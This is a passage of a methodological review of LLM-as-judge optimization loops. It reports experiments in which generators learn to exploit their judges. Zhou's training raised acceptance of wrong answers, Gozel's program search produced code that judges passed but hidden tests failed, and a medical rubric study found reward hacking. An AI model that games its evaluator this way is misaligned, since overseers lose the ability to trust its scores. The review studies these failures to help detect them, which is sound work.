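Because the model was judging its own work, the training might have made the judge more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou had the untrained model score wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. They had also become shorter on average, so length did not explain the higher acceptance rate. In a control run, Zhou rewarded answers that matched the answer key instead of answers the judge accepted. The gap between acceptance and accuracy then hardly changed, and accuracy rose by three percentage points.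 This suggests that the cause was rewarding the judge's approval, not the training method.

The size of such a gap depends on how often the generator is wrong. Let A be its accuracy, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and M the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − A)F − A·M ≤ 1 − A

Zhou's headline gap of 0.735 came from a generator that was right 21% of the time, which left room for a gap of up to 0.79. Zhou had kept accuracy low on purpose by having the model answer without reasoning first. When the model could reason, its starting accuracy was 76% to 88%, and the gap was only 0.09 to 0.13.

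The wrong answers also fooled judges that had played no part in the training. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 48% of the wrong answers from before training and 57% of those from after it. For Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 76% and 92%. Requiring Qwen, Llama and Gemma all to accept an answer still let through 55% of the wrong answers from after training. An office that checks its gains with a second judge therefore can't assume that a different brand of model will make different mistakes.

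Zhou found the same pattern without changing any weights. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and the judge picked one. Compared with taking a single program, choosing among all 16 raised the share that passed the hidden tests only from 27% to 29%, while the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true pass rate grew from 0.20 to 0.59.

### Making the judge answer first

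Zhou tried to reduce false acceptances by telling the judge to solve the problem again before giving its verdict. With the candidate answer in view, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers. In *commit-first judging*, the judge must write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate, and it accepts the candidate only if the two match. This cut false acceptances to 1.2%, with the candidate still visible in the prompt.

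A judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its rate of false acceptances can't exceed its own error rate. This judge got about 93% of the problems right on its own, so the rate should have been at most about 7%. It was 71.9%, so the judge that Zhou told to redo the work must have been relying on the answer it was shown. In another test, Zhou used a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate, and trained the generator against its verdicts. That judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers.

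Committing to its own answer first doesn't protect a judge that can't solve the problem. On the coding problems, committing first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a judge with 1.7 billion, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the remedy on a search like those developers run. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small programming tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them using a standard configuration from DeepEval, a widely used evaluation package. Each run had twelve rounds of eight programs, and each later round started from the best two programs of the round before. Half of the score came from the judge and half from tests the search could see. Hidden tests measured whether the programs were correct. Gozel counted a program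 as *diverged* if it scored at least 0.8 and failed the hidden tests.

| Task | Diverged with the ordinary judge, two runs | Diverged with the commit-first judge, two runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Parsing written durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the other two tasks, the generator wrote correct programs from the first round, so there was nothing to exploit.

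The winning interval program merged ranges that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge quoted the faulty line, described its effect accurately, and gave it as a reason for a perfect mark. Under commit-first judging, the judge wrote a correct program of its own, and programs with the bug no longer matched it.

On the duration task, the judge's own program accepted malformed input and passed only two thirds of the hidden checks. The search now favored programs that shared this mistake. One run ended with an average correctness of 0.667, the same as the judge's own program, although its score was 0.99. The other run recovered to 0.958. Both runs had ended fully correct with the ordinary judge.

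Gozel suggests asking the judge to solve the tasks before the loop starts and checking its answers, which costs a few pence. Opus solved the interval task in one of three attempts, while the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it in all three. Neither model solved the duration task. As an ordinary judge on the interval task, Haiku let through only 4 of 96 diverged programs, so a developer can't choose a judge by its general ability alone.

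Three attempts are only a rough guide, though. If Opus gets the interval task right only about a third of the time, it could easily have committed to a wrong program, and the clean result on that task may be partly luck. The evidence against commit-first judging is also thin, with only two runs on one task. Gozel founded a company that assesses automated evaluators and discloses this commercial interest.

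Gozel examined 24 default judge configurations in eight evaluation frameworks and found none that used this remedy. Nine prompted the judge to work through the problem with the candidate in view, the version that failed in Zhou's test.

The office can't use commit-first judging as it stands, because a report has no single correct summary to match. Its judge could read the report, list the main finding and the caveats, and only then look for them in the summary. Zhou leaves this kind of commitment for open-ended work to future research, so we can only guess whether it would help.

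### When revision does the damage

A loop can also fail because its judge can't distinguish better versions from worse ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert pictures of tables into HTML. The same model judged each result from the picture and the HTML, without a reference, and returned a score from 0 to 100 with a list of errors. The generator revised the table seven times. Afterwards, Kim compared every version with a reference using TEDS, which scores structure and content together from 0 to 1.

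The average TEDS fell from 0.792 to 0.772 on 476 financial tables. On 272 tables from mixed documents, it rose by 0.002, which is indistinguishable from no change, although 26% of these tables got worse and 21% got better.

The judge mostly missed the better versions. Using the reference to pick the best of the eight versions of each table would have raised the average score above that of the first attempt by 0.019 on the financial tables and 0.026 on the mixed ones. Picking the version with the judge's highest mark, or the earliest in a tie, lowered the average by 0.006 on the financial tables and raised it by 0.007 on the mixed ones. The judge gave equal marks to 49% of the pairs of different versions among the financial tables and 38% among the mixed ones. On 75 financial tables, two stronger judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also chose versions that were worse on average than the first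 attempt.

A stricter acceptance rule helped on only one of the two sets of tables. Requiring a gain of 20 marks raised the average by 0.012 on the mixed tables, though Kim picked that margin after seeing the results. On the financial tables, no margin beat keeping the first version, and margins of 60 or more rejected every revision.

To test whether the judge's comments were to blame, Kim reran the loop on some of the financial tables with only a general instruction to improve. On the 99 tables that both loops completed, the average decline was the same to within 0.0001. The generator was spoiling correct work, as in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues described earlier. In a further test without comments, Kim told the generator to keep the existing structure unless the picture clearly required a change. This cut severe losses on the financial tables from 3.6% to 0.8% but did not raise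 the average.

Some of the measured damage may not bother a reader. In one example, the reference puts a section label in an ordinary cell, the judge flagged this layout as hiding the hierarchy, and the generator turned the label into a heading across the full width. TEDS counts that change as an error, but Kim did not ask people which version they preferred. The average decline from unguided revision was 0.012 in an early test with 100 financial tables but vanished in later reruns.

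### Strategies tried on a different judge

Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, ran the experiment that most resembles the office's loop. They rewrote the instructions for answering law-exam questions from *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark that pairs each open question with reference answers. They used a simplified version of ProTeGi in which the generator is also the reviser and only the best prompt is kept after each round. They ran six rounds, using 60 questions for feedback and 240 to choose between prompts. The final scores come from 2,541 other questions.

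They ran the loop separately with a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, and a strict one, DeepSeek-V3, then had each judge score the strategies developed with the other. The table shows the gains over the benchmark's original prompt, in points out of 100.

| Generator | Strict feedback, strict judge | Lenient feedback, strict judge | Lenient feedback, lenient judge | Strict feedback, lenient judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
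| gpt-oss-20b | 3.40 | 7.17 | 5.45 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.79 | 3.50 | 4.20 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.72 | 3.92 | 6.51 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.97 | 12.06 | 6.74 | 5.77 |

Every strategy also improved scores under the judge that was not used to develop it, so none of the gains depended entirely on one judge's quirks. Strategies developed with the lenient judge transferred better, which Elganayni and colleagues attribute to the type of advice each judge gave. The lenient judge mostly pointed out omissions, which led to general plans for structuring an answer. The strict judge penalized unnecessary material, which led to narrow prohibitions, some of which named individual articles of the criminal code. They conclude that strict feedback causes overfitting to the judge and recommend developing prompts with a lenient one.

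Overfitting to the 60 training questions explains the scores at least as well as overfitting to the strict judge. Even under the strict judge, the strategy from lenient feedback was clearly better for two of the four generators, and the difference was less than a point for the other two. A strategy overfitted to the strict judge should have done especially well with that judge. Rules about individual articles look more like overfitting to the training questions, which would lower scores on new questions under any judge. Chance may also have contributed, because each combination of generator and judge had only one search.

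Combining the judges did not help much. When the loop used the lowest mark from a panel, the resulting strategy gained 0.79 points on the panel's score. The same strategy gained 0.99 points when scored by the lenient judge alone and lost 0.78 when scored by the strict one.

It is uncertain whether the answers became legally sounder, because no experts marked the test set. Elganayni and colleagues reviewed the ten questions with the largest gains and found the new answers more detailed and legally plausible, but all ten were also longer. Because these questions were chosen for their large gains, they are weak evidence of the typical gain. Wahi's contract-review loop did have a separate measure, which stayed flat while favored vocabulary raised the pass rate.

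### A loop with little sign of overfitting

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a revision loop that Zhang and Yang added to their study of judge versions. They *preregistered* the loop experiment, meaning they fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting results.

One experiment used 40 research proposals, ranging from ones that the old and new versions of a judge scored much alike to ones where the versions disagreed strongly. If a loop exploits a judge's peculiar standards, it should have the most opportunity to do so where the versions disagreed. A reviser from a different model family rewrote each proposal over six rounds using feedback from a stateless judge. For 20 of the proposals, the experiment also ran a control loop that replaced the feedback with a general instruction to improve. A judge from another family, which had given no feedback, then scored the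 results.

The loop raised scores by 0.304 standard deviations (interval 0.096 to 0.527) when its own judge marked the final versions again with fresh random seeds. Lucky marks did not explain the gain, since the marks recorded during the loop were no higher on average than the fresh ones. But the feedback itself seems to have added little. The held-out judge scored proposals revised with feedback only 0.062 standard deviations higher than generically revised ones (interval −0.174 to 0.302).

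An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that there is no effect, so Zhang and Yang also calculated how large an effect they could rule out. The standard error of the difference is about 0.121. The upper limit of a one-sided test at the 5% level is

0.062 + 1.645 × 0.121 ≈ 0.26

If the true advantage were 0.26 or more, a result as low as the one observed would occur at most 5% of the time. The researchers conclude that the loop produced no judge-specific gain of that size. They add that the data are compatible with gains of 0.10 to 0.25, and that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.34 or larger. The bound of 0.26 is loose because the total gain was only 0.304.

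The bound limits how much more the feedback raised the held-out judge's scores than a generic instruction did. A trick that pleased only the first judge would not raise those scores, so the difference would stay near zero. A more direct sign of such a trick is the part of a gain that disappears when the held-out judge does the scoring. Zhang and Yang tested whether that part was larger for the proposals on which the judge versions disagreed most. The correlation was 0.156, which is not significant, and with 40 proposals they could rule out only correlations of about 0.41 or more.

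Their control group also shows that a small sample can mislead, because the advantage of feedback looked significant after nine proposals but had disappeared at the planned twenty.

In both Kim's experiment and this one, a plain instruction to revise had about the same average effect as the judge's specific comments. That effect was harmful or neutral on tables that were already mostly right, but it raised the marks on research proposals.

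### What could explain the disagreement

The experiments differ in so many ways at once that their results can't be lined up along a single scale.

| Study | What the loop revised | What the judge saw | Rounds | Stand-in for task quality | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pan and colleagues (essays) | Answers | Essay, rubric, earlier drafts and comments | 5 | Human raters | With GPT-3.5, judge's marks rose above human marks, which fell in the last round |
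| Zhou | Weights | Problem and answer, no reference | 2 | Answer key | Acceptance 72% → 94%, accuracy 21% → 20% |
| Gozel | Answers (programs) | Program and rubric | 12 | Hidden tests | Most programs diverged on one task, about 40% on another, none on two |
| Kim | Answers (tables) | Picture and latest version, no reference | 7 | TEDS against a reference | Change of −0.020 and +0.002 |
| Elganayni and colleagues | Strategy | Answer and rubric; the benchmark has reference answers | 6 | The other judge, and a review of ten answers | Gains of 2.8 to 6.7 points with the same judge, 1.0 to 12.1 with the other |
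| Zhang and Yang | Answers (proposals) | Proposal and rubric, no history | 6 | A judge from another family | Gain of 0.304 SD, 0.062 SD better than generic revision |

**Shared context** is the only difference that a loop experiment has varied directly, in Pan and colleagues' four conditions. It probably explains much of the inflation in the essay marks, but it can't explain the whole disagreement, because Zhou's judge received only a problem and an answer and still accepted more and more wrong answers.

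The number of rounds doesn't explain the results. The gap took two rounds to appear in Zhou's experiment and one in Gozel's interval task, while Zhang and Yang found little after six. The number of candidates the judge chooses from may matter more. When Zhou tested this with programs, the gap grew as the number of candidates rose from one to 16. None of these studies ran a stateless loop on open-ended text for dozens of rounds, so it is a conjecture that a longer loop would change Zhang and Yang's result.

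The effect of **the strength of the reviser** is mostly conjecture too. Zhang and Yang describe their reviser as mild, and a more inventive one might find more to exploit. Pan and colleagues saw less divergence with the stronger model, but that model was also the judge. Kim came closest to testing the effect, keeping the judge fixed and trying five other generators on 100 tables. A generator with poor first attempts gained about 0.09, and one with good first attempts lost about 0.06. That comparison is better evidence of how much room there was for improvement than of skill at exploiting a judge.

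There is better evidence that **judge competence** matters. Zhou showed that committing to an answer first helps judges that can solve the problem and hurts one that can't. Gozel's two judges differed on the interval task as their own solutions would suggest. Competence protects less when the judge only rates the answer it is shown. Zhou's largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, still accepted 77% of the trained model's wrong answers.

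These experiments only partly tested the effect of **reference answers**. Zhou's control run scored answers by exact match with the answer key instead of the judge's opinion, and the inflation disappeared. None of the experiments compared a loop in which a model judge had the reference with one in which it didn't. The legal experiment used a benchmark with reference answers, but without expert marks, we can't tell whether the references kept the scores accurate.

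Differences in how researchers measured quality could alone explain part of the split. The experiments with the clearest divergence used human raters, an answer key or hidden tests. The two with the most reassuring results relied mainly on another model, and the wrong answers in Zhou's experiment fooled other models too. Zhang and Yang's control loop offers some protection against a weakness shared by both judges, because proposals revised with feedback that exploited it should have scored higher than the generically revised ones. The control would not detect polish that any revision adds and that impresses every model judge. Having experts score the original and revised proposals would test for this.

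## Comparisons that separate improvement from overfitting

When the loop ends, the summarizing office has its original strategy and a revised one that its judge marks higher. To find out why, the office can run both strategies on new reports, have another judge mark the summaries, ask engineers to rate them, or measure a result that doesn't require a judge. Each comparison tests a different explanation for the gain. The office also needs *control arms*, other strategies it tests in the same way, because a single before-and-after comparison can't show what caused the difference.

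### New reports or a new judge

In the office's example, 0.1 of the 0.3-mark gain was real improvement, and the rest came from the line "end with a sentence about limitations". The same judge will still show a gain of about 0.3 on held-out reports, because it overrates such sentences in every summary. A gain from the memorized line "The harbor report tested six beams" would have disappeared on those reports. So a gain on held-out cases is evidence against memorization, but it could still come from a flaw that affects the judge's scores on every case.

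The held-out reports also have to cover different subjects. If the office sets aside another report on the same harbor, the memorized fact may help there too.

Scoring the working summaries with a second judge tests for flaws peculiar to the first. If the second judge doesn't reward limitations sentences, its scores will show only the real gain of 0.1. But they won't expose the memorized fact, because "six beams" is correct in a summary of the harbor report and any competent judge will reward it. Wahi asks researchers to state whether a study provides independent inputs, independent evaluators or both.

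Wu and colleagues re-scored stored outputs in this way after using one Llama model both to guide their optimizer and to grade its prompts. Judges from other model families compared the stored answers from ten of their optimizer's prompts and ten of a rival's with reference answers. Wu's prompts had led by 4.68 to 4.50 with the Llama judge, and they stayed ahead with every other judge. Because the answers didn't change, randomness in the generator could not affect the result. The test is evidence against the lead coming from a preference peculiar to Llama, but it compares two optimizers and would not detect overfitting common to both.

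The office can also change the reports and the judge together, as Elganayni and colleagues did with their legal strategies. If the gain remains, neither memorized cases nor a flaw peculiar to the first judge can explain all of it. If the gain shrinks, the office needs scores from the other combinations to find the cause, so it should have both judges mark both sets of reports for the original and revised strategies.

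A smaller gain from the second judge may only mean that it uses a narrower range of scores on the same ten-point scale. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which studies training that updates a model's weights, partly avoids this problem by having both judges answer yes or no on the same criteria. It then counts how often the training judge marks a criterion as met when the second judge marks it as unmet.

### What two judges can share

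Agreement between judges is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the number of independent judges that a panel of k is worth is about

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between judges, which makes the nine equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges saw a contradiction that wasn't there. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the correlation was 0.206, and ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. At these correlations, two judges would be equivalent to between 1.4 and 1.7 independent ones.

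These figures come from outputs that nobody had optimized against the judges. A loop selects for outputs that its judge overrates, and the wrong answers in Zhou's arithmetic experiment show that other models can overrate such outputs too.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. One source of these errors, described in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), is that a judge accepts a wrong answer it would have given itself. This inflated the measured accuracy of weaker models, and in some cases of other models from the judge's own provider. The office's second judge should therefore come from a different provider than both the generator and the first judge.

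Judges can also agree because they share a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model trained against a medical rubric with its untrained version. Frontier models from three companies preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, judges of the same class preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The rubric left out faults that the judges noticed when they weren't following it, so copying the first judge's rubric into the second makes the check much weaker. The reversal doesn't show which verdict is right, since a judge going by general impression can miss medical content that a rubric covers.

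### Blind ratings and measured results

Human readers can test for preferences that the models share. The office gives an engineer a report and two summaries of it, one from each strategy, and asks which summary is more useful. The summaries appear in random order, with nothing to show which strategy produced which. Random order is useful with model judges too. Yang and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2.7, one of their more accurate judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the two answers.

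Raters may be able to tell which summaries are new even when the labels are hidden. If every new summary ends with a sentence about limitations, an engineer who has followed the loop will recognize the new ones, so the raters should be people who took no part in it. If they clearly prefer the new summaries, it is less likely that the loop only exploited a preference specific to models. It may still have exploited one that people and models share, such as a preference for confident prose.

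Some results can be checked without relying on a model's or a person's opinion. For example, the office could give engineers only the summary, ask them five factual questions about the report, and check their answers against a key. Gozel's programming experiment used hidden tests for the same purpose. Elegant wording doesn't help a program pass a test, but passing shows only that the program behaves correctly in the cases tested.

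### The original strategy, run again

The simplest control is to rerun the original strategy at the same time as the revised one. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, Martinez (2026) reviews attempts to make web pages more prominent in AI-written search answers, and warns that an unpaired before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of a change with randomness in the generator. Scores from round one can also mislead if the provider has since updated the generator.

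*What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) shows how much scores can vary when the prompt stays the same. The study compared nine ways of revising a prompt for a small Qwen model on five datasets with automatic scoring. Several searches ended with the starting prompt unchanged. On HotpotQA, repeated tests of that prompt gave accuracies from 36.2% to 37.6%, even though each figure was an average of three runs. On graduate-level science questions, the unchanged prompt scored 65.3% as the baseline and 66.4% as the output of a search, and 66.4% was the best score any of the nine methods achieved on that dataset.

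### Revision without feedback

In a generic revision, the reviser tries to improve the strategy without seeing any marks, comments or outputs. If this raises the score as much as revision with the judge's feedback does, the feedback did not cause the gain.

*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman et al., 2026) included this control in a test of an AI agent that drafted patents from scientific reports. A judge scored the drafts from 1 to 10 on five criteria, and the agent revised them over four rounds, with either the judge's report or only a request to improve. The scores are averages across nine inventions.

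| Agent setting | First draft | After generic revision | After guided revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little reasoning | 5.43 | 6.33 | 6.71 |
| Extended reasoning | 6.26 | 6.73 | 7.18 |

Generic revision produced 70% of the gain with little reasoning (0.90 of 1.28 points) and about half with extended reasoning. The remaining 0.38 and 0.45 points could come from better drafting or from adaptation to the judge, because the same judge wrote the reports and gave the final scores. In Zhang and Yang's experiment on research proposals, a separate judge gave the final scores, and the feedback added almost nothing measurable.

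Both of these experiments revised individual documents. Zhou and Cheng tested the control on reusable prompts:

| What the reviser saw | How the search screened drafts before the full validation test | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (starting prompt) | No search | 45.9% |
| Task description and current prompt | No screening | 47.3% |
| Task description and current prompt | Best of five on three examples each | 50.4% |
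| The same, plus failed examples | Best of five on three examples each | 53.9% |

A reviser that had read no examples could therefore get more than half of the 8-point gain. Screening more drafts added about 3 points by itself, so the office should give its generic arm the same number of drafts and the same acceptance rule as the main loop. Otherwise, it can't tell how much of the gain comes from the judge's comments and how much comes from having more drafts to choose from.

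The averages combine very different results across tasks. Revising from failures raised accuracy on one set of mathematics problems from 34.0% to 67.7%, but lowered it by 3.1 points on the science questions. The screened revisions written without examples did best on an instruction-following benchmark.

Feedback can cause a gain even when its diagnosis is wrong. Melcer and colleagues tested the eight sections of a successful logic-puzzle prompt, both separately and by leaving out one at a time. They found that the feedback had added incorrect instructions that improved the prompt's performance. Because deleting a line only tests its effect on the score, whether the line is true has to be checked separately.

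### A hand-written strategy with equal effort

The office may have written its original half page in ten minutes, in which case almost any serious attempt would beat it. A fairer comparison is with the best instructions a person can write, given the same working reports and about as many test runs as the loop used. If those instructions do as well as the loop's, the office didn't need the loop, even though the loop's gain may be real. If the writer never sees the judge's marks or comments, their instructions are also a version that nobody has fitted to the judge.

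Revising one answer more times than the other can reverse the result of a comparison. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) started with answers that a model had revised once without feedback and that still had the fault a user had complained about. When the model revised each answer again using the complaint, the judge preferred the new version to the old one. But when the model also revised the old version a second time without the complaint, the judge preferred that version to the one that used the complaint. The judge's original preference was therefore due to the extra revision rather than the user's complaint.

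### What each pattern of results suggests

| Pattern | Likely reading | What to check next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The score rises everywhere: on working and held-out reports, with both judges, and in blind ratings | The summaries improved | Whether engineers learn more from them |
| It rises only on the working reports | The strategy memorized cases, or selection favored a lucky draft | Whether the strategy contains facts from particular reports |
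| It rises only with the loop's judge, including on held-out reports | The strategy exploits a flaw peculiar to that judge | Whether the second judge can detect improvements of this size |
| It rises with both judges but not with human raters | The judges share a taste or a rubric | Whether the raters had the expertise and time to see a difference |
| Generic revision produces the same rise | The judge's feedback was unnecessary, but the gain may be real | How blind raters rank the original and both revisions |
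| The original strategy rises as much when re-run | Noise, or a change in the generator or judge | Anchor sets and the record of model versions |
| A hand-written strategy does as well | A person could have found the improvement | Which strategy is shorter and easier to maintain |

Real results are rarely this clear, because a gain usually shrinks instead of vanishing, several causes can contribute to it, and a comparison with few cases can miss a real improvement.

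### A worked case: the deep-research agent

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, ran more of these comparisons than most studies. Their generator, GPT-5.4, searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. GEPA revised its two system prompts, with GPT-5.5 as the reviser. Each report received a score from 0 to 1:

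score = G × (0.25L + 0.30R + 0.30F + 0.15N)

G is 1 if the report contains the right answer and 0 otherwise. L is the share of cited links that exist in the collection, R is the share of cited sources that are relevant to the claim, and F is the share that support it. N measures whether the citations are numbered properly. Code calculates L, N and most cases of G, with near misses on G passed to a model. Small OpenAI models are used to score R and F.

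The researchers grouped the questions by source article so that no topic appeared in more than one set. They used 24 questions for the reviser to learn from, another 24 to choose between strategies, and 500 for the final test. They call the starting strategy the *seed*, but also use that word for the random seed of a search.

| Questions | Number | Starting strategy | Best strategy | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
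| Validation questions | 24 | 0.672 | 0.874 | 0.202 |
| New topics | 500 | 0.702 | 0.781 | 0.079 |
| Exact training questions | 24 | 0.695 | 0.784 | 0.090 |
| New questions on training topics | 96 | 0.593 | 0.705 | 0.112 |

The gain on new topics was well above zero (interval 0.051 to 0.107), but the validation gain was 2.6 times as large. Two more searches with different random seeds gained 0.130 and 0.112 on the same 500 questions, so the improvement did not depend on one lucky search.

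### Did the memorized answers help?

Nearly half of the best strategy, by word count, was an answer key of training questions, answers and source addresses. This answer key is unlikely to explain the inflated validation gain, because the validation questions shared no topics with the training ones. Lumer and colleagues attribute the inflation to choosing the winner with a noisy judge on only 24 questions.

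They also conclude that the answer key gave no benefit even on the questions it contained, since the gain there was only 0.090. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the sample is small and the starting strategy already answered 22 of the 24 questions correctly, which left little room for improvement. The figures for the 500-question test imply that the gain had a standard deviation of about 0.32 across questions. If the gain varied as much across the 24 training questions, the interval around 0.090 would run from about −0.04 to 0.22, which includes both zero and the validation gain.

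Another test removed the answer key and two examples that contained answers, but kept the general rules. The rules tell the agent to put the answer first, attach one claim to each citation, check that the cited page supports the claim, and cite only documents from the collection. On 100 new questions, the average score was 0.684 for the starting strategy, 0.731 for this shortened version, and 0.767 for the best strategy.

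The recipe kept 57% of the gain. It did not differ significantly from the best strategy, which fits the view that the answer key was useless. But its advantage over the starting strategy was not significant either (0.047, interval −0.011 to 0.106). Lumer and colleagues call the recipe a hand-written baseline, but they made it by deleting parts of a strategy that the search had found, so its result doesn't show that a person could have written those rules without the search.

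### Checks on the agent's judge

To test whether OpenAI's judges favored an OpenAI agent, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 re-score 12 held-out tasks. The gain was 0.129 with Claude and 0.069 with the original judges. This is mildly reassuring, but with 12 tasks the standard error would be about 0.09, so neither gain is clearly different from zero. The test can't show that the gain is larger with Claude, and it would miss any preference that the two model families share.

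For the human check, one of the authors labeled 48 pairs of claims and cited sources without seeing the judges' decisions. The published agreement figures cover 45 of them. The original judge of factual support agreed with the author on 80.0% of pairs, and the judge of relevance on 77.8%. These look similar, but *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.60 for factual support and only 0.23 for relevance:

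kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported figures imply chance agreement of about 50% for factual support and 71% for relevance. If most sources are relevant, two raters who usually answer "yes" will often agree without looking closely.

These labels test the judges on individual citations, but not whether the best strategy improved the citations. In seven of the nine disagreements about factual support, the judge was too generous. If this happened more often with the best strategy's citations, it would inflate the gain. Separate results for each strategy would show whether it did, but 45 pairs are too few to split. Labels from an independent rater would also be more convincing than an author's.

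The link check, which uses no model, is the best evidence that the improvement isn't just a change in how the judges score. On 200 held-out questions, the share of links that existed in the collection rose from 82.7% to 91.3%. Given the weights in the formula, and ignoring changes in G, this increase accounts for a little over a quarter of the improvement in citations. But a link can exist without supporting the claim beside it. According to the judge, the share of citations that supported their claims rose from 52.7% to 62.2%.

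### Detailed feedback against a single number

Lumer and colleagues also tested which type of feedback helped the reviser. One version of the reviser saw results and reasons for each criterion, while the other saw only one overall number. They ran two searches with each version, then used a common judge to score the resulting strategies on 120 new questions. Scores rose by 0.075 on average with detailed feedback and fell by 0.021 with the single number.

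The loss is very uncertain because there were only two searches. One of the searches that used the single number accepted no revision, so its change was zero. The other must have lost about 0.042, which is within the noise for 120 questions. The result suggests that a single number didn't help, but not that it does harm. Written suggestions also helped in Zhao and colleagues' chart-drawing experiment.

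The study did not test a reviser that sees no feedback. The single-number searches are the closest substitute, and their failure suggests that asking GPT-5.5 for another draft would not have been enough. In a check on six questions, the best strategy used about 32% more tokens per question, mostly because the agent read more material. Part of the gain may therefore come from extra reading, which is useful but requires more tokens on every question.

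Memorization can't explain the gain on new topics, and the link check shows that at least some of that gain doesn't depend on a judge's assessment. It is still uncertain whether readers would find the reports better supported.

### Human raters make mistakes too

It is fair to ask why the office should trust engineers over its judge, since people disagree, get tired and like good prose. One reason is that the loop has not spent five rounds adapting to the engineers. Another is that random mistakes usually weaken a blind comparison without reversing it. Suppose the new summaries are better for 70% of reports, and an engineer picks the better one 75% of the time. The new summaries will win

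0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 60%

of comparisons. The engineers understate the improvement but still point in the right direction. A consistent preference for something the loop added is more dangerous, because extra raters with the same preference won't correct it.

The office should have at least two engineers rate some of the same pairs independently. If they agree no more often than chance, the ratings can't settle the question. The cause may be careless raters, a vague question, or summaries of nearly equal quality. High agreement is useful but doesn't prove the raters are right, since they may all prefer the longer summary.

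Expertise matters most for faults that don't show on the surface. Koike-Akino and colleagues compared their judge's scores with those of a professional patent attorney on 22 drafts. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no such relationship.

| Criterion | Correlation with the attorney | Judge's average score above the attorney's |
| --- | --- | --- |
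| Figure quality | 0.83 | 2.61 |
| Technical disclosure | 0.62 | 3.41 |
| Readiness to file | 0.21 | 1.57 |
| Strength of the legal claims | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Resilience during examination | 0.04 | 1.58 |
| Overall | 0.72 | 1.85 |

The overall correlation between the judge's and the attorney's scores looks good, but they agree very weakly about the claims, which define what a patent protects. Their average scores for claims almost match, so an office that compared only averages would conclude that the judge was well calibrated. With one attorney and 22 drafts, the weak agreement could be the fault of either the judge or the attorney. A second attorney's scores would show how much agreement to expect between experts.

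Style can bias experts too. The literature review in Kim's paper on table recognition cites a study in which fabricated citations and formatting shifted both human and model judgments. It also cites a comparison across 20 language tasks in which agreement depended on the task, the quality being judged and the annotators' expertise. The office can reduce this bias by asking specific questions, such as whether the summary omits a caveat that would change a decision. It can also include the generically revised summaries, because if both revisions are equally polished, a preference between them is less likely to come from polish alone.

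A direct measure is better evidence than ratings when it captures what the office wants and the office chose it before seeing the results. For example, if engineers use the summaries to decide which reports to read in full, the office can measure how often they skip a report they needed. That is more informative than asking whether they liked the summary, as long as the engineers using the old summaries and those using the new ones do similar work.

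A number isn't better evidence just because code produced it. Martinez traces a popular claim that rewriting a web page can increase its visibility in AI search by "up to 40%" to an experiment that had already put the page among five documents supplied to the model. Adding quotations raised the page's share of the answer, weighted by position, from 19.3% to 27.2%. The experiment didn't measure whether a search engine would find the page or anyone would click on it. The office's five-question quiz is similarly limited because it tests recall of facts, not whether an engineer makes a better decision. If the office gives the quiz results to the reviser, the quiz becomes part of the judge, and the office will need a different measure to check the gains.

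## Noise, selection and repeated use of the same test cases

Even with well-chosen judges and raters, the worse of two strategies can score higher by chance. The summarizing office saw a gain of 0.3 marks. Whether that is good evidence of improvement depends on how many reports it tested, how many strategies it tried, and how often it had used the same reports before.

### Four sources of variation

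If the office repeated its whole project, it would draw different reports, the generator would write different summaries, the judge would give the same summary different marks, and the reviser would arrive at a different strategy.

The first three affect any test of two finished strategies, S and S′. Suppose the office tests both on n reports, has the generator write g summaries per report with each strategy, and has the judge mark each summary j times. The average difference between S′ and S then has a standard error of

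√[V_case/n + V_gen/(ng) + V_judge/(ngj)]

V_case is the variance in the true benefit of S′ from report to report. V_gen and V_judge are the variances that the generator and the judge add to a single difference. The table uses invented values of 0.36, 0.36 and 0.64.

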